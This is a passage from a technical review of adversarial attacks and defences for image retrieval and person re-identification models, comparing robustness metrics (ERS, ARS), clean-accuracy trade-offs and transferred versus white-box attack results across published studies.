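Re-identification systems often have to work with cameras that were not in their training data. To test this, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on one dataset and evaluated it on the other. The table again gives mAP (%) on clean queries and under FNA at 8/255.

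| Training and test data | Undefended | Fresh attacks on distances | Dual-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, then Duke | 15.1 → 0.2 | 16.5 → 4.5 | 19.1 → 6.2 |
| Duke, then Market | 25.2 → 0.3 | 19.5 → 6.3 | 21.9 → 7.9 |

Robustness carried over to new datasets less well than accuracy did. When the dual-invariant ResNet-50 was trained and tested on the same dataset, its mAP under attack was 47% of its clean mAP on both Market and Duke. When it was tested on a new dataset, its clean mAP was much lower, and its mAP under attack was 32% to 36% of that lower figure.

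Without an attack, both defences improved mAP on new cameras when the model was trained on Market and tested on Duke, but lowered it in the reverse direction. Gong and colleagues, however, found that GOAT lowered clean mAP in both directions, from 18.9% to 11.4% for Market to Duke and from 19.6% to 18.5% for Duke to Market. Their own colour-based defence raised it from 18.9% to 21.5% for Market to Duke and left it almost unchanged, at 19.4%, for Duke to Market. The improvement could come from greater tolerance of colour differences between cameras, whether or not the model is also hard to attack.

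## Robustness gained and clean accuracy lost on the retrieval benchmarks

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is easier to compare on CUB, CARS and SOP than in person re-identification, because the main defences use the same network (ResNet-18), perturbation budget (8/255) and robustness score (ERS). The table takes the CA-TRIDE results from Tian and colleagues and the rest from Zhou and Patel. Each cell gives clean R@1 in per cent, then ERS. Step counts refer to the attack used in training.

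| Defence | PGD steps | CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.9 / 3.8 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 62.9 / 4.0 |
| EST | 8 | 37.1 / 7.9 | 57.1 / 4.4 | 52.7 / 19.0 |
| EST | 32 | 8.5 / 5.3 | 30.7 / 7.3 | 46.0 / 31.7 |
| ACT | 8 | 30.6 / 31.3 | 46.8 / 39.8 | 45.3 / 49.5 |
| ACT | 32 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 43.4 / 38.6 | 47.5 / 50.8 |
| HM | 8 | 38.0 / 32.4 | 63.2 / 42.4 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
| HM | 32 | 36.5 / 35.9 | 62.3 / 44.9 | 47.7 / 61.8 |
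| HM with ICS | 8 | 37.2 / 33.5 | 61.7 / 47.9 | 48.3 / 61.2 |
| HM with ICS | 32 | 34.9 / 36.0 | 60.2 / 46.0 | 46.8 / 61.6 |
| CA-TRIDE | 16 | 34.9 / 38.6 | 60.7 / 47.7 | 48.3 / 62.4 |

EST, ACT and the undefended model use random sampling. HM uses soft-hard sources and the rising target. ICS is the added intra-class structure term.

The later defences make a large practical difference. One of the attacks in ERS brings other classes closer to the query than its true matches, which reduces an undefended model's R@1 to zero on all three datasets. Under the same attack, CA-TRIDE keeps an R@1 of 20.6% on CUB, 40.6% on CARS and 45.1% on SOP, and the SOP figure is close to its clean R@1.

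CA-TRIDE has the highest ERS on CUB and SOP. On CARS, HM with ICS trained with 8 steps did slightly better than CA-TRIDE on both measures, but Tian and colleagues compared CA-TRIDE with the 32-step version.

The next table gives the clean cost in points of R@1, using the 32-step versions of the older defences.

| Defence | CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EST | 45.4 | 31.8 | 16.9 |
| ACT | 26.4 | 19.1 | 15.4 |
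| HM | 17.4 | 0.2 | 15.2 |
| HM with ICS | 19.0 | 2.3 | 16.1 |
| CA-TRIDE | 19.0 | 1.8 | 14.6 |

On CUB, R@1 falls from 53.9% to 27.5% with ACT, a loss of about half, and to 34.9% with HM and ICS, a loss of about a third. Kira and colleagues put the loss from published defences at about 15 to 26 points on CUB and SOP, which agrees with the table if EST is left out. Their range does not cover CARS, where HM seems to cause almost no loss.

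### Why robustness looks nearly free on CARS

The undefended CARS model used random triplets, while HM used soft-hard ones. Better sampling improves a model even without attacks. When Roth and colleagues trained undefended ResNet-50 models with otherwise identical settings, switching from random to soft-hard triplets raised R@1 from 58.5% to 61.6% on CUB, from 70.6% to 77.6% on CARS and from 67.9% to 73.5% on SOP.

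The gain was largest on CARS, at 7.0 points. If an undefended ResNet-18 gained as much from soft-hard sampling, it would reach about 69.5%, and HM would reduce clean accuracy by about 7 points instead of 0.2. ACT used the same random sampling as the undefended model, so its loss of 19.1 points on CARS is a fairer measure of that defence's effect on clean accuracy.

Sampling also matters more when training includes attacks. On CUB, soft-hard sampling raised R@1 by 1.8 points for Zhou and Patel's undefended model and by about 12 points for ACT and HM. Part of this larger gain comes from weaker training attacks, since soft-hard sampling supplies more triplets that HM leaves unchanged or ACT makes easier.

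The mAP figures on CARS look even stranger, with HM at 35.3%, well above the undefended model's 23.8%. Better sampling cannot fully explain this, because EST with 8 steps also has a higher mAP (30.3%) than the undefended model, despite random sampling and a lower R@1. The undefended results and the 32-step results for EST and ACT match those in the 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which gives a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas Zhou and Patel give 0.001. A change in training or in how mAP was calculated could explain the difference, so R@1 is safer than mAP for comparing the two papers.

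### Disagreement about the undefended model

Tian and colleagues list an R@1 of 58.9% for the undefended CUB model, while the earlier papers list 53.9%. Their other three figures for clean images (R@2, mAP and a clustering score) match the earlier ones, so 58.9% is probably a copying error. With 58.9% as the baseline, CA-TRIDE would lose 24.0 points of R@1 on CUB instead of 19.0, and ACT would lose 31.4.

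The loss of clean accuracy may still be larger than the 53.9% baseline suggests. Zhou and colleagues trained all models with the same architecture for the same number of epochs and noted that the undefended ones overfitted. Their undefended ResNet-50 reached 53.3% on CUB with random triplets, compared with 58.5% for Roth and colleagues.

The gap is much wider with semi-hard triplets. Roth and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 60.1%, better than with random triplets. Undefended ResNet-18 models with the same sampling reached only 39.7% in the 2021 experiments and 44.0% in Zhou and Patel's, far below their results with random triplets. The smaller network could explain a few points of this gap, but it could hardly explain all 16 to 20.

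### How a collapsed model earns a good score

ERS does not include clean accuracy, so a model can score well even if it retrieves almost nothing correctly. On CUB, the collapsed HM model described earlier had an ERS of 29.7 and an R@1 of 0.8%, while a working HM model with semi-hard targets had an ERS of 29.6 and an R@1 of 38.4%. The table shows how both models reach nearly the same total.

| Entry | Collapsed, raw | Collapsed, score | Working, raw | Working, score |
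|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA+ | Rank 19.8% | 39.6 | Rank 10.9% | 21.8 |
| CA− | Rank 92.4% | 7.6 | Rank 50.5% | 49.5 |
| QA+ | Rank 42.0% | 84.0 | Rank 10.8% | 21.6 |
| QA− | Rank 51.9% | 48.1 | Rank 44.6% | 55.4 |
| TMA | Cosine 1.000 | 0.0 | Cosine 0.680 | 32.0 |
| ES:D | Distance 0.000 | 100.0 | Distance 0.722 | 63.9 |
| ES:R | R@1 1.2% | 1.2 | R@1 13.3% | 13.3 |
| LTM | R@1 1.2% | 1.2 | R@1 11.2% | 11.2 |
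| GTM | R@1 1.0% | 1.0 | R@1 25.8% | 25.8 |
| GTT | Stays in 14.1% of cases | 14.1 | Stays in 1.2% of cases | 1.2 |
| Sum | | 296.8 | | 295.7 |
| ERS | | 29.7 | | 29.6 |

A third of the collapsed model's total comes from ES:D, where the model gets full marks because no attack can move its vectors. Another 84 points come from QA+, because altering the query hardly changes the rank of a random candidate. But the rankings are not stable, since an altered candidate fell from near the top to 92.4% of the way down, probably because tiny differences between almost identical vectors determine the order.

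The undefended model has an ERS of 3.8, even though it retrieves a correct bird first for more than half of all queries. ERS is therefore useful only alongside clean R@1 and a check for collapse. Even then, similar scores for two models can come from different entries.

### Measuring how far an attack gets

Tian and colleagues proposed the Adversarial Resistance Score (ARS) as a replacement for ERS. It compares what an attack achieved with what it set out to achieve:

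score = 100 · (1 − (result − start) / (goal − start)).

For example, if an attacker tries to raise a candidate from 50% of the way down the ranking to the top but gets it only to 15.5%, the attack has covered 69% of the distance and the model scores 31. For attacks that try to reduce R@1 to zero, the score is the percentage of the model's clean R@1 that remains. ARS leaves out TMA and ES:D and averages the other eight entries.

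ARS corrects two weaknesses of ERS. First, ERS assumes that every candidate an attacker wants to raise starts at a rank of 50%, while ARS can use the actual starting rank. Second, ERS counts R@1 under attack directly. If an attack on R@1 has no effect on a model with a clean R@1 of 34.9%, the model scores only about 35 of 100 points for that attack under ERS, but can score all 100 under ARS.

The published comparison applies the first correction only partly. For ACT and HM, the ARS scores for all four attacks on rank exactly match what the formula gives for previously published averages when every candidate is assumed to start at 50% or 1%. Tian and colleagues therefore seem to have used actual starting ranks only for their own method. The effect is probably small, because the average starting ranks are close to 50% and 1%.

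Both scores put the defences in the same order, but ARS gives CA-TRIDE a larger lead.

| Defence | CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| ACT | 40.3 | 41.4 | 54.9 |
| HM with ICS | 47.2 | 52.9 | 77.7 |
| CA-TRIDE | 51.6 | 57.2 | 81.3 |

CA-TRIDE leads HM by 3.6 to 4.4 points of ARS, compared with 0.8 to 2.6 points of ERS.

The second correction makes it easier for a collapsed model to get a high ARS. The collapsed model had a clean R@1 of 0.8% and scored 1.0% to 1.2% under the three attacks on R@1. Because those attacks did not lower its R@1, each entry is at least 100. Even with these entries capped at 100, the collapsed model's ARS would be about 62, higher than CA-TRIDE's 51.6 on CUB and the roughly 35 that the working HM model would get.

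A less accurate model can also score higher on ARS even when neither model has collapsed. If an attack reduces one model's R@1 from 60% to 20% and another's from 20% to 10%, the first still finds twice as many correct matches under attack, but its ARS is 33 and the second's is 50. ARS measures the share of accuracy that remains under attack, so it has to be read alongside clean accuracy. ERS partly combines the two, which is why it gives the collapsed model fewer points.

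### What the cosine attack measures

Tian and colleagues dropped TMA because it uses cosine similarity, although cosine and Euclidean distance rank unit-length vectors in the same order. An attack written in terms of distance would also produce the same image, because a pixel change that raises the cosine lowers the distance, and PGD uses only the sign of each gradient.

Their own measurements of CA-TRIDE models, shown in the table, support the earlier explanation that cosines are high after TMA because the embedding has shrunk. The cosine in the second row is calculated from the mean distance between images of different classes, so it is slightly higher than the true average cosine if the distances vary.

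| Measurement | CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between classes | 0.287 | 0.325 | 0.664 |
| Corresponding cosine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cosine after TMA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Average largest shift | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Shift divided by mean distance | 56% | 40% | 21% |
| Clean R@1 that survives the same shift attack | 62% | 64% | 89% |

On CUB, a typical pair of different birds already has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 before any attack, and TMA raises it only to 0.97. The model still scores only 3 out of 100 on ERS, as if the attack had almost completely succeeded.

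The ARS formula could correct this. With a start of 0.96, a goal of 1 and a result of 0.97, CA-TRIDE would score roughly 70 on CUB, and by the same calculation about 75 on CARS and 90 on SOP. These estimates are imprecise because the published cosines have only two decimal places, but they suggest that adjusting TMA for its starting point would be better than dropping it.

ES:D, which Tian and colleagues also excluded, has the opposite problem. Shrinkage raises this entry of ERS even if the ranking is no safer. Relative to the mean distance, CA-TRIDE's shift on CUB is more than twice as large as on SOP, and the model loses a larger share of its R@1 on CUB. This difference in robustness does not show in the average shifts themselves, which are nearly the same on all three datasets.

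A better entry would be the average shift divided by the mean distance between clean test images, which Tian and colleagues use to compare training attacks. If a model collapses completely, both numbers are close to zero and the ratio is meaningless, so papers would need to report the mean distance too.

The relative shift still does not account for how well an embedding separates its classes. On CUB, images of the same class are 0.226 apart on average, 0.061 closer than images of different classes. The average shift of 0.16 is 2.6 times this gap. On SOP, the gap is 0.226 and the shift is 0.6 times the gap. This difference may better explain why CUB is harder to defend, although R@1 depends on the nearest images, not on averages.

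### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore details that a small perturbation can imitate or erase. Some of those details may also help distinguish real images. Ignoring them is a particular problem when a model must retrieve classes it has never seen, because details that were unnecessary for the training classes may be essential for the new ones.

Roth and colleagues found a related effect in models trained without attacks. They measured how evenly the training images' vectors vary across the directions of the embedding space. When most of the variation lay in a few directions, R@1 on new classes tended to be lower, with a correlation stronger than −0.63. The average distances within and between classes did not predict R@1 consistently across the three datasets.

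Occasionally swapping the positive and the negative during training encouraged the network to keep features it did not need to tell the training classes apart. With distance-weighted triplets, this raised R@1 on CARS from 79.1% to 81.2% but made little difference on CUB and SOP.

If adversarial training also leaves fewer useful directions, that would explain why defended models do worse on new classes, as well as a loss of accuracy that uniform shrinkage alone cannot cause. Measuring the spread of directions in defended models would test this.

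Another part of the loss may come from overwriting what the network learned before metric training. Roth and colleagues measured how well a ResNet-50 retrieves images when trained only on ImageNet classification, with an untrained final layer. The table compares its R@1 with that of their random-triplet model and the HM model trained with 32 steps.

| Model | CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 43.8 | 36.4 | 48.7 |
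| ResNet-50, random triplets | 58.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| ResNet-18, HM | 36.5 | 62.3 | 47.7 |

On CUB, the defended model retrieves birds less accurately than a network that has had no metric training at all. On SOP, the two are about equal. The comparison is not exact because the defended network is smaller, but it suggests that adversarial training can destroy useful pretrained features. On CARS, the pretrained features are much weaker and most of the accuracy comes from metric training, which may be another reason why the defended model loses less accuracy there.

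A larger network helps only a little. With ACT on CUB, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised R@1 from 27.5% to 31.7% and ERS from 33.9 to 36.2. The defended ResNet-50 was still 21.6 points less accurate than its undefended version.

The first gains in robustness come with the largest losses in clean accuracy. The next table shows how R@1 and ERS changed for HM with the rising target as the training attack became longer. All models used soft-hard sampling.

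| PGD steps | R@1 (%) | ERS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| 8 | 38.0 | 32.4 |
| 16 | 37.0 | 34.5 |
| 32 | 36.5 | 35.9 |

The first two steps lowered R@1 by 8.2 points and raised ERS by 5.5. Going from 2 steps to 8 lowered R@1 by another 9.5 points but raised ERS by 20.7. Beyond 8 steps, both figures changed little. Mild adversarial training is therefore a poor compromise here, since it lowers accuracy considerably and leaves the model easy to attack.

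The drop in clean accuracy varies between training setups. The ensemble trained by Ke lost almost no clean accuracy on CUB, but it used different networks and a loss function that compares images with learned representatives of each class. Its evaluation did not use ERS, so it cannot be included in the main table.

### Comparing defences at a fixed clean loss

Most defence papers report one final model per setting, which makes it hard to compare a more accurate model with a more robust one. But Tian and colleagues tuned CA-TRIDE to match HM's clean accuracy, so its 2.6-point ERS lead on CUB is easy to interpret.

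The limit that Kira and colleagues set on clean-accuracy loss for place recognition is a more general solution. The table applies a similar rule to the published ResNet-18 results on CUB. It lists the model with the highest ERS for each allowed drop in clean accuracy from 53.9%.

| Allowed loss of R@1 | Best model | R@1 (%) | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | ACT, soft-hard, 4 steps | 49.3 | 7.1 |
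| 10 points | HM with rising target and ICS, 2 steps | 45.2 | 15.2 |
| 15 points | HM with fixed target of −0.1, 4 steps | 40.0 | 24.7 |
| 20 points | CA-TRIDE, 16 steps | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| 30 points | HM with random sources, rising target and ICS, 8 steps | 25.7 | 40.2 |

No single method is the most robust at every allowed loss of clean accuracy. If the allowed loss is five points, the best method is barely more robust than an undefended model. Most of the available robustness is gained between a loss of 10 and 20 points, and larger losses add little.

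The cut-off for lost clean accuracy can matter a great deal. An HM model with soft-hard sources and random targets lost 5.6 points and reached an ERS of 13.7, nearly twice the best score among models that lost no more than five points. A full curve of robustness against clean accuracy does not depend on a cut-off, and Kira and colleagues report one alongside their budget.

The models in the table were also selected by their test results, so they look slightly better than they would on new data. Avoiding this bias requires a separate validation set, but the standard splits of CUB, CARS and SOP contain only training and test classes, so researchers would have to set aside some training classes and select checkpoints on those.

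The loss of clean accuracy also needs to be measured against the right baseline. Kira and colleagues trained a "clean twin" of their SuperVLAD model, with the same data and schedule but no attacks, to separate the effect of the defence from that of further training. Compared with this twin, their defence lowered clean R@1 by 1.6 to 19.3 points, depending on the test set. For HM on CARS, a clean twin would be an undefended ResNet-18 trained on soft-hard triplets.

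## How defended models fare against transferred attacks

The robustness scores for CUB, CARS and SOP all come from white-box attacks, which require the defended model's weights. A company that keeps its model private is more likely to face transferred attacks, which use perturbations computed on a different network. Zhou and Patel did not run transferred attacks because they regard white-box results as an upper bound on the damage, since an attacker with the weights can use any perturbation that an attacker without them could find.

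### When the bound holds

Let D(r) be the damage that a perturbation r does to the target, for example the number of points by which it lowers R@1. If both attackers have the same budget, neither can do more damage than the worst permitted perturbation:

D(transferred) ≤ max D(r)

D(white-box) ≤ max D(r).

These inequalities do not determine which of the two attacks is stronger. White-box results give an approximate upper limit on transferred damage only if the white-box attack does close to the maximum possible damage. Suppose the worst perturbation would reduce a model's R@1 from 70% to 20%, but PGD only reduces it to 60%. A transferred attack that reduces it to 30% would then do four times as much damage as the white-box attack.

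PGD can get stuck when a defence masks gradients. Zhou and Patel cite earlier research to rule this out for adversarial training. But even with usable gradients, an attack can be weak because its objective is a poor proxy for the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues' 2020 experiments on MNIST show how a weak attack can make an undefended model look almost immune. They altered a query to lower a chosen candidate in the ranking while keeping the query's other top results in place. Their usual attack compares the distance to the candidate with the distances to other gallery images, while a simpler version only increases or decreases the distance to the candidate. With a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, the usual attack moved the candidate from 0.5% to 8.6% of the way down the ranking, but the simpler one moved it only to 0.8% on the same undefended network.

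Deep hashing has a similar history. The centre-code attack lowered CgAT's mAP by 6 to 12 points more than any of six older white-box attacks had. Before that attack existed, the published white-box results were not a reliable upper bound on the damage a transferred attack could do.

The bound also applies only to attacks with the same budget and aim. If small perturbations transfer poorly, an attacker can use larger ones, which did far more damage to the model that Yang and colleagues trained to resist universal perturbations.

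### How much the bound leaves open

Even a valid bound gives only a range for the transferred result, from the white-box result at the lower end to, in practice, clean accuracy at the upper end. The width of this range determines whether a transferred test is worth running.

The white-box attack that brings other classes closer than true matches lowers CA-TRIDE's R@1 by only 3.2 points on SOP, compared with 14.3 on CUB and 20.1 on CARS. If that attack is close to the worst case, a transferred version can lower R@1 by no more than these amounts, which leaves a narrow range of possible drops on SOP. For the dual-invariant ResNet-50 in person re-identification, white-box attacks lower mAP on Market by 36.5 points, so transferred attacks could lower it by anything up to that amount.

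White-box results also poorly predict where in the range a transferred attack will fall. In their 2020 experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained three undefended networks on MNIST and three on Fashion-MNIST. White-box attacks that raised a candidate from the middle of the ranking were slightly stronger on Fashion-MNIST for all three architectures, but attacks transferred between architectures were weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The transferred attacks raised candidates that started 50% of the way down the ranking to between 34.3% and 44.3% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 24.4% to 35.1% on MNIST.

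### Why the choice of surrogate matters

A simple calculation shows what makes an attack transfer. Suppose that, for small changes to an image, the attacker's objective on the target model is linear, with gradient gᵢ at pixel value i. A white-box attacker with budget ε changes every pixel value by ε in the helpful direction and gains

ε · Σ |gᵢ|.

An attacker with a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient hᵢ instead and gains

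ε · Σ gᵢ · sign(hᵢ).

Pixels where the two gradients have the same sign add to this gain, and the others subtract from it. Let p be the share of Σ |gᵢ| that comes from pixels where the signs agree. Then

transferred gain / white-box gain = 2p − 1.

If the signs agree only by chance, p is about 0.5 and the perturbation has no effect on average. A p of 0.6 gives 20% of the white-box gain, and a p of 0.8 gives 60%.

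A defence can therefore reduce transferred damage in two ways. It can make the target less sensitive overall, which reduces Σ |gᵢ| and also weakens white-box attacks. It can also make the target rely on different features than the surrogate does, which lowers p. Once the target is fixed, p depends only on the attacker's choice of surrogate, and a surrogate trained similarly to the defended target may raise p again.

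The surrogate and the target can each be ordinary or defended, which gives four combinations to test. Most experiments cover only ordinary surrogates, but the MNIST experiments by Zhou and colleagues cover all four combinations. They trained three ordinary networks and two with the defence later known as EST, all with the same small architecture but different weights. The next table shows how far attacks moved candidates in the ranking. The budget was probably 0.3 of the pixel range, since the white-box results match those at that budget.

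| Surrogate | Target | Raised from 50% to | Lowered from about 2% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 22.6–27.9% | 9.4–13.5% |
| Defended | Ordinary | about 37% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Ordinary | Defended | about 45% | 3.1–3.4% |
| Defended | Defended | 39.6% | 4.9% |
| None (white-box) | Ordinary | 2.1–2.7% | 88–94% |
| None (white-box) | Defended | 30.3% | 7.0% |

Attacks crafted on the defended surrogate raised candidates by about 10 points against a defended target, twice as far as attacks crafted on ordinary surrogates, but the ordinary surrogates worked better against ordinary targets.

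When raising candidates, transferred attacks achieved about 53% of the movement of a white-box attack on the same kind of target if the surrogate and target had the same kind of training, whether ordinary or defended. They achieved only 26% to 27% if the training differed. These shares do not convert directly into values of p, because ranks do not change linearly with the perturbation. But they suggest that much of a defended model's apparent resistance to ordinary surrogates comes from a training mismatch that an attacker can remove.

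For attacks that lower a candidate's rank, the results fall in the same order but differ in relative size. On ordinary targets, these attacks were far weaker when transferred than when white-box, regardless of the surrogate. On defended targets, attacks from a defended surrogate again had more than twice the effect of those from an ordinary one.

This is strong evidence for one architecture on small pictures of digits, where EST works well, but much weaker evidence about photographs. The defended surrogates also had the same architecture and training method as their targets, both of which an attacker would have to know or guess.

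### Measurements on defended re-identification models

The most extensive results on defended targets in realistic photographs come from person re-identification. The table gives mAP on Market, in per cent. All the surrogates were ordinary models, and a range shows the spread of results across several surrogates.

| Target's training | Target | Surrogate | Budget | Clean | Transferred | White-box |
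|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | ResNet-50 | Three other models | 5/255 | 77.5 | 24.7–38.7 | 0.4 |
| Stored attacks | ResNet-50 | The same three | 5/255 | 76.7 | 70.5–72.7 | 0.3–1.4* |
| Undefended | DenseNet | ResNet-50 | Not given | 72.2 | 15.8 | 4.3* |
| GOAT | DenseNet | ResNet-50 | Not given | 66.9 | 46.4 | 8.6* |
| Colour training and rescaling | DenseNet | ResNet-50 | Not given | 70.3 | 60.7 | 27.8* |
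| Fresh attacks on distances | ResNet-50 | Six models | 8/255 | 67.2 | 60.5–65.3 | 28.4 |
| Dual-invariant | ResNet-50 | The same six | 8/255 | 68.5 | 62.7–67.0 | 32.0 |
| Dual-invariant | APNet | The same six | 8/255 | 73.3 | 68.8–72.6 | 37.4 |

White-box figures marked with an asterisk come from a separate test. For stored attacks and GOAT, that test attacked the queries of a ResNet-50 at 8/255. For the other two, it used metric-IFGSM at 5/255. The first two rows come from Bai and colleagues, except for the white-box figure for the defended model. The transferred results in the next three rows come from Gong and colleagues, and the last three rows come from Zhou, Zhao and colleagues.

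In every row, the transferred attack did less damage than the white-box one, which is consistent with the bound. But the bound is of little use for predicting transferred results, since stored-attack training gives almost no white-box robustness yet has some of the best transferred results in the table.

### Stored training attacks

Bai and colleagues tested their stored-attack defence on four attacked versions of the Market gallery, one for each of their ordinary models. The attack pushed each gallery picture away from queries of the same person in about six steps of 1/255.

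The next table shows mAP, in per cent, before and after adding the defence. Each row is a target, and each column is the ordinary model used to attack the gallery. The triplet ResNet-50 was trained with triplet loss, and the other three models with cross-entropy.

| Target | Clean | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | Triplet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.5 → 76.7 | 0.4 → 74.1 | 26.9 → 72.6 | 24.7 → 70.5 | 38.7 → 72.7 |
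| ResNeXt-50 | 78.2 → 76.7 | 25.1 → 70.5 | 0.5 → 76.2 | 28.9 → 68.7 | 47.1 → 72.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.1 → 77.3 | 29.4 → 72.5 | 36.0 → 72.8 | 0.5 → 76.9 | 48.9 → 73.4 |
| Triplet ResNet-50 | 67.9 → 59.9 | 24.1 → 53.6 | 32.9 → 52.8 | 29.3 → 51.0 | 0.2 → 57.5 |

When the attacked gallery came from a different model, the undefended targets lost 30 to 53 points of mAP, while the defended ones lost 4 to 9 points from their clean level.

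The defended models did even better when the attack on the gallery was generated against their own ordinary predecessor, losing at most 2.6 points. This was a white-box attack on the predecessor but a transferred attack on the defended model. The defended model had trained on perturbations from the same predecessor, which explains why it handled them best. The training helped less against attacks from other architectures, but the benefit was still large, which suggests that ordinary networks share many of the patterns the defended model learned to ignore.

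If transferred attacks are the only threat, stored-attack training seems to protect a model well with little loss of clean accuracy. With cross-entropy loss, it lowered clean mAP by at most 1.8 points, and the defended ResNet-50 stayed above 70% under transferred attacks. The dual-invariant ResNet-50 reaches only 68.5% on clean queries. The two methods are only loosely comparable, though, because Bai and colleagues used a smaller budget and attacked the gallery instead of the queries.

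Stored-attack training fails almost completely under white-box attacks, which matters even if the operator keeps the weights secret. The training recipe is public, so an attacker can train a copy on similar photographs and compute perturbations on it. On MNIST, perturbations transferred about twice as well when the surrogate and target had the same kind of training. If that also holds here, perturbations from such a copy could do much more damage than those from the ordinary models that Bai and colleagues used.

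### Stronger ways to transfer an attack

An attack that is weaker on its own surrogate can transfer better. Bai and colleagues compared plain iterative attacks with a version that adds momentum, so that each step also follows the average direction of earlier steps. Momentum made the attack slightly weaker on the surrogate, a ResNet-50, leaving an mAP of 0.8% instead of 0.4%. But it made the attack stronger when transferred to an undefended DenseNet-121, lowering mAP to 25.5% instead of 29.4%. Bai and colleagues suggest that perturbations overfit the model that produced them, and momentum seems to reduce this.

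Attacking several surrogates at once helps the attacker more. The attacker averages the models' distance objectives and looks for one perturbation that works on every model. The best single surrogate reduced the undefended ResNet-50 to 24.7% with the plain attack, while three surrogates together reduced it to 14.6%.

The tests on defended models used only the plain attack, with one surrogate at a time. An attacker without access to the weights could therefore cause losses larger than the 4 to 9 points measured, even with ordinary surrogates.

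A transferred test also needs an undefended control. Some networks resist transferred attacks without any defence, so a researcher could otherwise credit a defence with resistance that comes from the architecture. HACNN, a re-identification network that uses attention, kept an mAP of 38.0% under the momentum attack from the ResNet-50. The ordinary ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121 and triplet ResNet-50 kept at most 25.5%, although the ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121 were more accurate than HACNN on clean images.

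### Fresh training attacks and six surrogates

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues attacked their defended models with perturbations from six ordinary networks. Four were convolutional networks without special attention modules: three ResNets of different sizes and OSNet, a small network designed for re-identification. The others were APNet and a vision transformer (ViT). The table shows how many points of mAP a defended ResNet-50 lost to each surrogate under FNA at 8/255, with white-box attacks for comparison.

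| Surrogate | Market, fresh attacks | Market, dual-invariant | Duke, fresh attacks | Duke, dual-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| OSNet | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| APNet | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| ViT | 6.7 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| None (white-box) | 38.8 | 36.5 | 30.7 | 29.3 |

Even attacks from the best surrogate did only 12% to 17% as much damage as the white-box attack. R@1 also fell little. For the dual-invariant ResNet-50 on Market, attacks from the ViT surrogate lowered it from 88.2% to 84.3%, while the white-box attack lowered it to 55.2%.

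The ViT was the strongest surrogate in every column, although its architecture differs most from the target's. A surrogate with the same architecture as the target had only a small advantage on Market and none on Duke. The same was true when the target was an APNet. So similar architecture seems to matter less for a defended target than one might expect, perhaps because defence training has already changed which features the network uses. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues do not explain why the ViT did so well. Its results show that testing with ResNets alone can miss more than half of the transferred damage.

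Under transferred attacks, the method of Zhou, Zhao and colleagues has a higher mAP than the baseline trained on fresh distance attacks with every surrogate, and they conclude that it is more robust to these attacks. On Duke, however, its mAP falls about as much as the baseline's, so its lead there comes from higher clean accuracy. On Market, its mAP falls 0.4 to 0.8 points less than the baseline's.

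SMA, which only moves the query away from its clean position, transferred less well than FNA, which also uses pictures of other people. With the ViT surrogate, the dual-invariant model on Market kept 64.3% under SMA and 62.7% under FNA. SMA was the weaker attack in white-box tests too.

These experiments have no undefended control, so they cannot show how much of the resistance comes from the defence. The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that most of it does, since similar perturbations lowered the scores of undefended models by at least 30 points at a smaller perturbation budget. The experiments also did not test a defended surrogate. If using one doubled the damage, as it did on MNIST, the loss from a ResNet-50 surrogate on Market would rise from 2.7 to about 5 points, still far below the white-box loss of 36.5. That estimate rests on experiments with handwritten digits, so it is little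 more than a guess.

The figures above are averages for one surrogate at a time, but an attacker can try several on the same query. An attack built on the ResNet-101 may succeed on some queries where one built on the ViT fails. Accuracy against the best of six perturbations for each query would therefore be lower than in any row of the table.

### An attack trained to transfer

Deep mis-ranking, an attack published in 2020, trains a network to generate perturbations instead of computing each one with PGD. It combines features from several levels of the network so that the perturbations depend less on any one model. Gong and colleagues trained it on a ResNet-50 and attacked a DenseNet with the resulting images.

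This attack was much more damaging than those from the six surrogates. It reduced the undefended model's mAP from 72.2% to 15.8%. The mAP of GOAT, which trains on fresh attacks, fell from 66.9% to 46.4%. The defence by Gong and colleagues relies on colour changes and rescaling instead of training on attacks, and its mAP fell from 70.3% to 60.7%. Adding the rescaling step to GOAT raised its mAP under attack to 50.7%.

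This comparison is more useful than one between defences alone because it includes an undefended model. Compared with that model, GOAT lost 5.3 points of clean mAP and gained 30.6 points under attack. Gong and colleagues do not give the perturbation budget, so it is unclear whether the attack was stronger than those of Zhou, Zhao and colleagues because of its design or because it used larger perturbations.

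Attacks can transfer almost completely between closely related networks. Gong and colleagues also attacked a stronger re-identification model built, like the surrogate, on a ResNet-50. With re-ranking, its mAP dropped from 94.2% to 4.8%. The mAP of a model built on a modified ResNet-101 dropped from 95.3% to 25.9%. With the colour and rescaling defence, the two models had mAPs of 91.2% and 90.1% under attack.

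Those excellent-looking last figures may not hold against an attacker who knows the method, because the surrogate apparently had no rescaling step and such an attacker could add one. The white-box results also call for caution. The defence left an mAP of 60.1% under white-box SMA, about the same as the 60.7% under the transferred attack, although a white-box attack should normally do more damage. Either the transferred attack had a much larger budget or the SMA test was weak. Stronger white-box attacks do exist, since metric-IFGSM reduced mAP to 27.8%.

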